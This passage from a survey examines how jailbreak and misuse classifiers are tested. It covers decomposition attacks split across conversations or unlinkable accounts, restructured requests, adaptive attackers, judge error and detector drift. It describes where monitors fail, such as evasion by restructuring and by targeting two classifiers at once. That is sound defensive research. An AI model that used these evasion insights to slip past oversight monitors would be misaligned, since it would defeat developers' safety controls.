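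The timing figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best thresholds on the test data. Setting them in advance lowered Gemma's figures by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of the harmful period is also uncertain. Language models labelled it, and their labels matched exactly in only 67.5% of the 40 conversations that were labelled twice.

Monitors often flagged conversations because of harmful requests that the agent did not carry out. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which it refused at what would have been its first harmful step.

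Each call covers everything said so far, so the computation grows faster than the number of calls. Over 20 messages of equal length, a monitor that starts afresh each time has to process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages' worth of text, though storing intermediate results can avoid much of the repetition. Pramod and colleagues also averaged five scores per message for the models they ran themselves.

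A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. The test also used synthetic conversations, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on them are not evidence that the monitor is robust to someone deliberately trying to evade it.

### Memory across conversations

A conversation monitor keeps no record of a user's earlier conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests a monitor that tracks each user across conversations. A version of Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on divided requests, scores each request, and the system keeps the user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. A language model then reads these together and decides whether they form a harmful pattern. Storing the most suspicious requests works better than storing the most recent ones, because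 a long run of harmless requests would push suspicious ones out of a list of recent requests.

This memory raised AUC from 71 to 86 when Llama-3-70B made the final decision, but only from 76 to 79 when the much smaller Llama Guard did, so recognising a pattern across requests seems to require a fairly capable model. The memory adds one model call for each new request.

This design is another cascade. For a user with 400 past requests, the final model reads only 30, or 7.5%. If the parts of a harmful project get ordinary scores, most of them will never reach the final model. Brown and colleagues found that false positives still rose significantly when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

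Their monitor also assumes that the company can trace all of a person's requests to one user. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and compares each new request with every earlier request from anyone. It is a similarity-based classifier whose encoder was trained to place the parts of one harmful project close together, even if they concern different subjects, and to keep harmless requests away from them. The system blocks a request whose embedding is close enough to that of an earlier one. To limit false positives, it first uses an ordinary encoder to check whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one, and if so, it reuses the earlier verdict.

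TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful projects that were absent from its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the user had received one or two answers. Automated attackers that adapted to the system still succeeded 18% of the time.

Each request needs only one quick pass through each encoder, but the system has to store a representation of every request it has ever received. It can also block one person because of what someone else asked earlier. The harmless requests in the test came from general collections of instructions, so the false positive rate could be much higher for specialists.

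Even a perfect measure of how requests are related wouldn't show who receives the answers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that if a service cannot link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can keep trying, no monitor that relies on requests alone can reliably stop divided requests while blocking few harmless ones. They also prove that stronger identity checks would help but would reduce access and privacy.

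### Action against accounts

Developers also use evidence that is too weak to justify blocking any single request. As described earlier, OpenAI looks more closely at accounts that reach certain thresholds of flags, and people review some of those accounts. To illustrate what such a threshold can achieve, suppose that a classifier flags 5% of the requests in a harmful project, 0.1% of most people's harmless requests and 10% of a security specialist's harmless requests. Each person sends 60 requests, the classifier's errors are independent, and an account goes to a reviewer after two flags.

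| Who sends the 60 requests | Chance of review |
|---|---|
| Someone with a harmful project, from one account | 81% |
| The same person, with six requests from each of ten accounts | 28% for at least one account |
| An ordinary user | 0.2% |
| A security specialist | 99% |

The classifier misses 95% of the harmful requests, but a person who sends them all from one account still crosses the threshold for human review 81% of the time. The specialist is even more likely to cross it, so suspending accounts automatically would be a mistake. A reviewer has to read the requests and decide whether they fit a legitimate job.

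For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations. Its monitors use more context for users it considers high-risk, and Astra refuses a broader range of potentially risky cybersecurity requests from higher-risk accounts. Someone who splits a project into separate requests could therefore face stricter treatment as evidence accumulates, even if no single request would have justified it.

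These measures depend on OpenAI's assessment of the account, which is the first stage of another cascade. A user whose requests all look ordinary may never be rated high-risk, even though conversations like hers most need to be read together. OpenAI's announcement of the change included no figure for recall on divided requests, so it doesn't show how much the extra context helps.

### Other providers, missing records and privacy

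Even a company that could link all of its own accounts could miss parts of a project. A user can split the project between companies, or do some of it with an open model on her own computer, where no company monitors it. Companies could see more of these projects by sharing information about users, but this would reduce users' privacy. OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common system for rating how serious jailbreaks are, but such ratings wouldn't link one person's requests across companies.

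Some services keep no record of conversations, often because business customers don't want a supplier to hold their data. A monitor on such a service can check the current conversation but can't compare it with past ones. OpenAI's earlier decision to block high-risk messages on these services, instead of relying on later action against accounts, therefore makes sense. But blocking high-risk messages does little to stop a harmful project whose messages are each low-risk.

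Keeping records also creates a privacy problem. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A question about a medical symptom and another about employment law may each be unremarkable, but together they can reveal a great deal about the person who asked them. A monitor that links conversations to find a few attackers also makes such connections for millions of harmless users, and human review exposes some of this information to the company's staff.

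A company can reduce the intrusion by storing scores instead of text, deleting records after a fixed period, or linking conversations only after a serious flag, but each choice also discards evidence. If the cooking website deletes its records every week, it can't connect a visitor's question about flour one week with their question about yeast the next, so it will miss their interest in bread.

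## How should a classifier be tested for this weakness?

A classifier may flag a restructured request because it detects the harmful purpose, or only because the form is unusual. Recall can be equally high in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones, and forms absent from the classifier's training.

### Harmful and harmless requests in the same form

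Suppose the cooking website collects 1,000 requests for help with bread, which its rule forbids, and 1,000 for help with soup, which it allows. It restructures every request in the same way and runs both the original and restructured versions, 4,000 texts in all, through its classifier.

| | Plain | Restructured |
|---|---|---|
| Help with bread (forbidden) | 95% flagged | 90% flagged |
| Help with soup (allowed) | 1% flagged | 85% flagged |

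Without the restructured soup requests, the website would have reported a recall of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags bread requests 94 percentage points more often than soup requests when both are plain, but only 5 points more often when both are restructured. It has therefore learned the structure and hardly responds to the purpose.

People often have harmless reasons to write in that form, such as dividing a long task into parts or pasting tables and code into a question, and this classifier would block most of those requests. It would probably also miss the next form an attacker tries.

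Two published experiments cover parts of this design. Wang, Wei and colleagues kept the grammar of harmful prompts but made the subjects harmless, and their probes still flagged most of the altered prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) changed the form of harmful requests instead, testing 850 of them with and without an added string of characters from a known attack. Their main detector, MTK, compares the guarded model's internal states for a prompt with its states for 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. When the guarded model was Llama-3-8B, MTK flagged 97% of the requests without the string and 0.7% with it. With Mistral-7B, it flagged over 99% of both sets. The same comparison would work for structural changes, although an added string is not one.

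### Forms absent from training

A developer can pass the paired test for one form by training the classifier on harmful and harmless examples of that form. To find out how the classifier handles other forms, the tester has to keep whole families of structures out of the training data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much an ordinary train-test split can inflate a classifier's score. Fomin trained probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 99.6 on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on, but only 91.2 when each dataset was held out in turn. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Since eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right.

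Fomin also checked which features of the internal states the probes relied on. If *w* is a feature's weight in the full classifier and *w*₋ᵢ its weight after training without dataset *i*, the feature's *retention* is

*r* = minᵢ (*w*₋ᵢ / *w*)

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.1, so it mostly reflects that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets in this way. Several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

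To test a classifier on a jailbreak structure it hasn't seen, the tester has to remove that structure from all the training datasets. Holding out individual datasets isn't quite enough, because the same structure can appear in several of them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this procedure to a different kind of attack, in which users try to make an assistant reveal its hidden instructions. In each round, the researchers kept one of four attack families out of training and tested the detector on it. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so a stricter test would also take harmless requests from an unfamiliar source.

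After repairing a weakness, a developer should repeat the test on every family, because improving recall on one can lower it on others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with examples resembling the added-string attack. With Llama-3-8B, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral-7B, recall on the attack fell, and average recall on the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

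### Thresholds from ordinary traffic

Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate works only if the tester measures that rate on realistic requests. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless messages from real chatbot users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the messages in one collection, depending on the guarded model. In a second collection, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and guarded model flagged more than 5%.

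Setting the threshold on real users' messages brought the false positive rate back to about 5% but lowered recall. With Llama-2-7B as the guarded model, MTK's average recall over twelve attack families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. A developer who tested only on tidy prompts would have reported 96.5%.

AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages over all thresholds. For the family that divides a request into parts, MTK's AUC was between 92 and 96 with all four guarded models, yet its recall ranged from 12% to 86% at the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless messages. For the added-string family with Llama-2-7B, recall was 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. The scores were packed into a narrow band just below the threshold, much like those of Reflex-Guard's structured prompts. At a target false positive rate of 1%, no detector that uses internal states averaged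 more than 41.6% recall. The guarded models were small and old, so these figures don't describe current products, but any classifier with tightly packed scores can behave this way.

Measuring a low false positive rate also takes many harmless examples. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless requests, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. With only 200 requests, a classifier with a true rate of 1% would flag none of them about 13% of the time.

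A classifier's accuracy also depends on which text it reads. In *SoK*, Wang and colleagues found that the same detection model had a much lower false positive rate when it read the answer together with the request. Comparing recall at default settings would hide part of that advantage, because with fewer false positives the operator could lower the threshold and catch more harmful requests.

### Attackers who adapt

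Recall on a fixed set of prompts can overstate safety because a determined attacker revises any prompt the classifier blocks. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each one.

Fixed prompts are still useful for comparing two versions of a classifier, because both versions face the same test. To support a claim about security, the tester also needs people or programs that adapt their attacks to the classifier's responses. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores has an easier task than one who sees only refusals, because each attempt reveals more. A real service may also suspend an account after repeated flags, so a test without suspensions can make a system look weaker than it is in use.

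### Four measures of robustness

When many people attack a system freely, the *attack success rate* is the share of their attempts that succeed. Other measures are the number of different vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts, the hours until the first success, and how much detail the best answer contains compared with an unguarded model's answer. The four measures can rank systems differently for safety, as in this invented example.

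| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attempts | 100 | 20 |
| Different strategies that worked | 1 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hours to the first success | 40 | 2 |
| Detail in the best answer | 80% | 10% |

System B has the lower attack success rate, but only because one tester made a hundred attempts on system A with the only strategy that works against it. System A has fewer weaknesses, and they take longer to find. But that strategy gets a nearly full answer from system A, while the ten that work against system B get very little.

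Each measure also depends on how the tester counts. Trying many variants of one failed idea lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts, as with Anthropic's red-teaming counts. Hours come closer to measuring the effort an attack takes, but an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner, and computing time can't be converted into hours of either person's work. Averaging the hours of successful testers also leaves out everyone who gave up.

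Even if nobody succeeds, the number of hours spent trying puts an upper limit on the likely success rate. If successes occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which is about 5% when λ*T* = 3. After 300 hours without a success, the true rate could therefore still be as high as one per 100 hours.

The level of detail in an answer is the measure most closely tied to the harm the answer could do, but someone has to grade it. The other measures also require someone to decide which answers count as successes.

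### JailMeter and the judging of success

Researchers usually leave that decision to a *judge*, a language model or classifier that reads the answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such judges in *JailMeter*. They combined 60 harmful questions with eleven attack methods, sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded obvious refusals. People labelled 330 of the remaining answers, counting an answer as a success only if the model had understood the question's intent and answered it completely.

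The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report.

| Who judged | Answers counted as successes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 73 (22%) | |
| Llama Guard | 0 (0%) | 78% |
| HarmBench's prompted judge | 112 (34%) | 80% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 305 (92%) | 29% |
| JailMeter | 74 (22%) | 97% |

The success rate for the same answers would range from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. JailbreakRadar's judge tended to count any willing reply as a success, even if it did not provide what was requested. Llama Guard found none of the successes but was still right 78% of the time, because 78% of the answers were failures. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose a judge.

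JailMeter first removes material that could distract the judge. It splits an answer into short passages and extracts those that bear on the original question. Two further steps score the extract for relevance and conciseness, each from 0 to 1, and combine the scores as

quality = relevance − β(1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for unnecessary material. The system revises the extract until the quality stops improving, and a final step decides whether the extract answers the question. With the same underlying model, the final step alone reached 88% accuracy, so the extraction accounts for much of the gain.

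Restructuring a request can change it so much that the model answers a different question. If the cooking assistant responds to a disguised question about bread with advice on soup, the attack has failed. Huang and colleagues found much lower success rates than the original papers had reported for some methods that restate, divide or repeatedly rewrite a request.

JailMeter's definition of success also has drawbacks. It counts an incomplete answer as a failure, although someone who lacks a single step may need only part of an answer. In conversations with several turns, it examines only the last answer. Some of the other judges were built to detect harm or policy violations, so some of their disagreement with the annotators reflects a different definition rather than a mistake. JailMeter checks answers for completeness but not for harm, so the tester must already know that the question was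 harmful.

False positives by the judge are most misleading when a defence is strong. If a share *s* of attacks truly succeed, and the judge has recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the measured success rate is

*Rs* + *F*(1 − *s*)

Suppose a judge labels 95% of successful attacks as successful, but also 5% of failed ones. If 1% of attacks on a defence succeed, the measured success rate will be 5.9%. If only 0.1% succeed, it will still be 5.1%, so a tenfold improvement almost disappears. Errors of this size are realistic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges on 300 examples, a third of them harmless look-alikes, and one judge had a false positive rate of 26.8%. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that a HarmBench judge had labelled harmful, only three gave practical help with causing harm. When few attacks succeed, people should read every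 apparent success.

### Decay and retraining

A test result also goes out of date as attacks change. Piet and colleagues' detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. To measure this kind of change, they built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. For 3,000 of the jailbreaks, they simulated which templates people would have used each day, based on archived votes for 76 templates on a public website. Half of the simulated users chose among the most popular templates and half among those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites.

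Piet and colleagues first trained their detector, a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters, on a month of human labels. Retraining it each week on all the data so far, with its own verdicts as labels, cut its miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels gave the same result, so the detector's own labels were good enough.

The method depends on having enough human labels at the start and retraining often. With only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, recall was 97.3% with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with none. Retraining only on the half of requests that the detector classified with the least confidence lowered recall slightly, from 98.0% without retraining to 97.8%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

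Self-training also can't teach a detector about attacks it labels as harmless. On two unfamiliar families of program-generated attacks, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A second method, *active monitoring*, caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that produced a harmful answer, replaces the payload with each of ten other harmful questions, and flags the prompt if the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm. Because this tests a template's effect, it can detect templates that look unfamiliar. But it needs a replaceable payload, which a structural jailbreak may not have.

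The slow change that made self-training work may partly be a product of the simulation, since each of the 76 templates appears about 39 times on average. Each attack was also a single message. The results show that retraining can keep up with popular templates, but not that it can do so with new structures.

### Shifts in a classifier's scores

An operator rarely has correct labels for current traffic, but can always see the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a change in the distribution of scores can reveal new attacks. The monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set by computing

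*D* = maxₓ |*F*(recent, *x*) − *F*(reference, *x*)|

where *F* is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the reference scores but only 70% of recent ones are at or below 0.5, *D* is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold set on harmless traffic.

Leong ran 800 trials, combining four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each trial began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 altered prompts, mostly harmful. In 86.8% of trials, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching harmless stream. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise the alarm.

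Real attacks rarely arrive 300 in a row. In simulations that steadily mixed altered prompts with unaltered ones, about 20% of prompts had to be altered before the monitor detected the change 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations could detect a share of 4%, but needed about 930 prompts to do so. Both shares are far higher than the share of harmful requests in ordinary traffic. When the harmless prompts came from several sources, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

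Testers can easily mistake a response to form for a response to harm, as one of the five changes shows. This change placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut off every text after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms because the form had changed.

The same attack can also move two classifiers' scores in opposite directions. Leong tested two classifiers on 22 harmful prompts with additions designed to defeat one of them, a small classifier called DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored the prompts close to 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless prompts, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. These counts don't give a reliable detection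 rate, because every run reused the same 22 prompts and the software cut off the addition in four of those prompts.

They do suggest comparing two classifiers on each request. In a related test, Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. The comparison is less reliable against an attacker who targets both classifiers at once. When Leong paired two closely related versions of DeBERTa, an attacker with full access to both got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. A restructured request that both classifiers score as harmless would cause no disagreement or shift in scores, so attacks may be getting through even when the monitor raises no alerts.

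### Predicting a classifier's errors

When privacy rules prevent people from reading requests, an operator can use a second model to identify which of the classifier's verdicts are likely to be wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this with three classifiers and 13 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. The second model received each request with the classifier's verdict and predicted whether the verdict was correct.

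The best results came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions. It predicted whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were correct with 84% accuracy. Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, so assuming that it never erred would have been 26 points less accurate. For the other two classifiers, the best gains over this assumption were 11 and 14 points. Because there are only two possible verdicts, predicting that one is wrong amounts to giving the other. The gains therefore measure how much better GPT-5.4 classifies these requests than the classifiers do, and they would shrink if GPT-5.4 and the classifier misread the same restructured requests.

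For smaller models that gave a probability with each prediction, the stated confidence differed from accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. An operator therefore can't average these probabilities to estimate a classifier's accuracy on private traffic. Ranking verdicts by probability worked better. Between 33% and 44% of all verdicts were wrong, but Faulkner and colleagues reduced the share of errors to 15% by keeping only the top 37.5% to 52%. An operator could send the remaining requests to a more expensive classifier.

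### What a developer should report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a stated low false positive rate, along with the false positive rate on realistic traffic. An outsider also needs the paired and held-out results and a description of the attackers to judge a claim about restructured requests. For the cooking website, such a report might contain the following invented entries.

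| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | Version 3 of the classifier, September 2026, with and without the assistant's own refusals |
| False positives | 0.1% of 50,000 ordinary requests and 2% of 5,000 from brewers and people with coeliac disease |
| Paired test | All four rates for plain and restructured requests about bread and soup, at the threshold in use |
| Held-out structures | Average recall of 60% on five structures absent from training, and 35% on the worst |
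| Attackers | 30 paid testers, 600 hours and 9,000 attempts; testers saw blocks but not scores |
| Successes | Four strategies, the first after 11 hours; the best answer had 60% of the detail of an unguarded one |
| Judge | Two people read every apparent success and 500 randomly chosen failures |
| Change over time | Recall on new attacks three months later, before and after retraining |

Comparing the results with and without refusals shows how much protection the classifier adds. The classifier's result on its worst held-out structure matters more than its average, because an attacker who finds that structure can keep using it.

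A developer may have good reason not to publish the prompts or describe the structures, since either could help attackers. But it can still publish the numbers and let an independent tester with access to the system check them on structures the developer has never seen.
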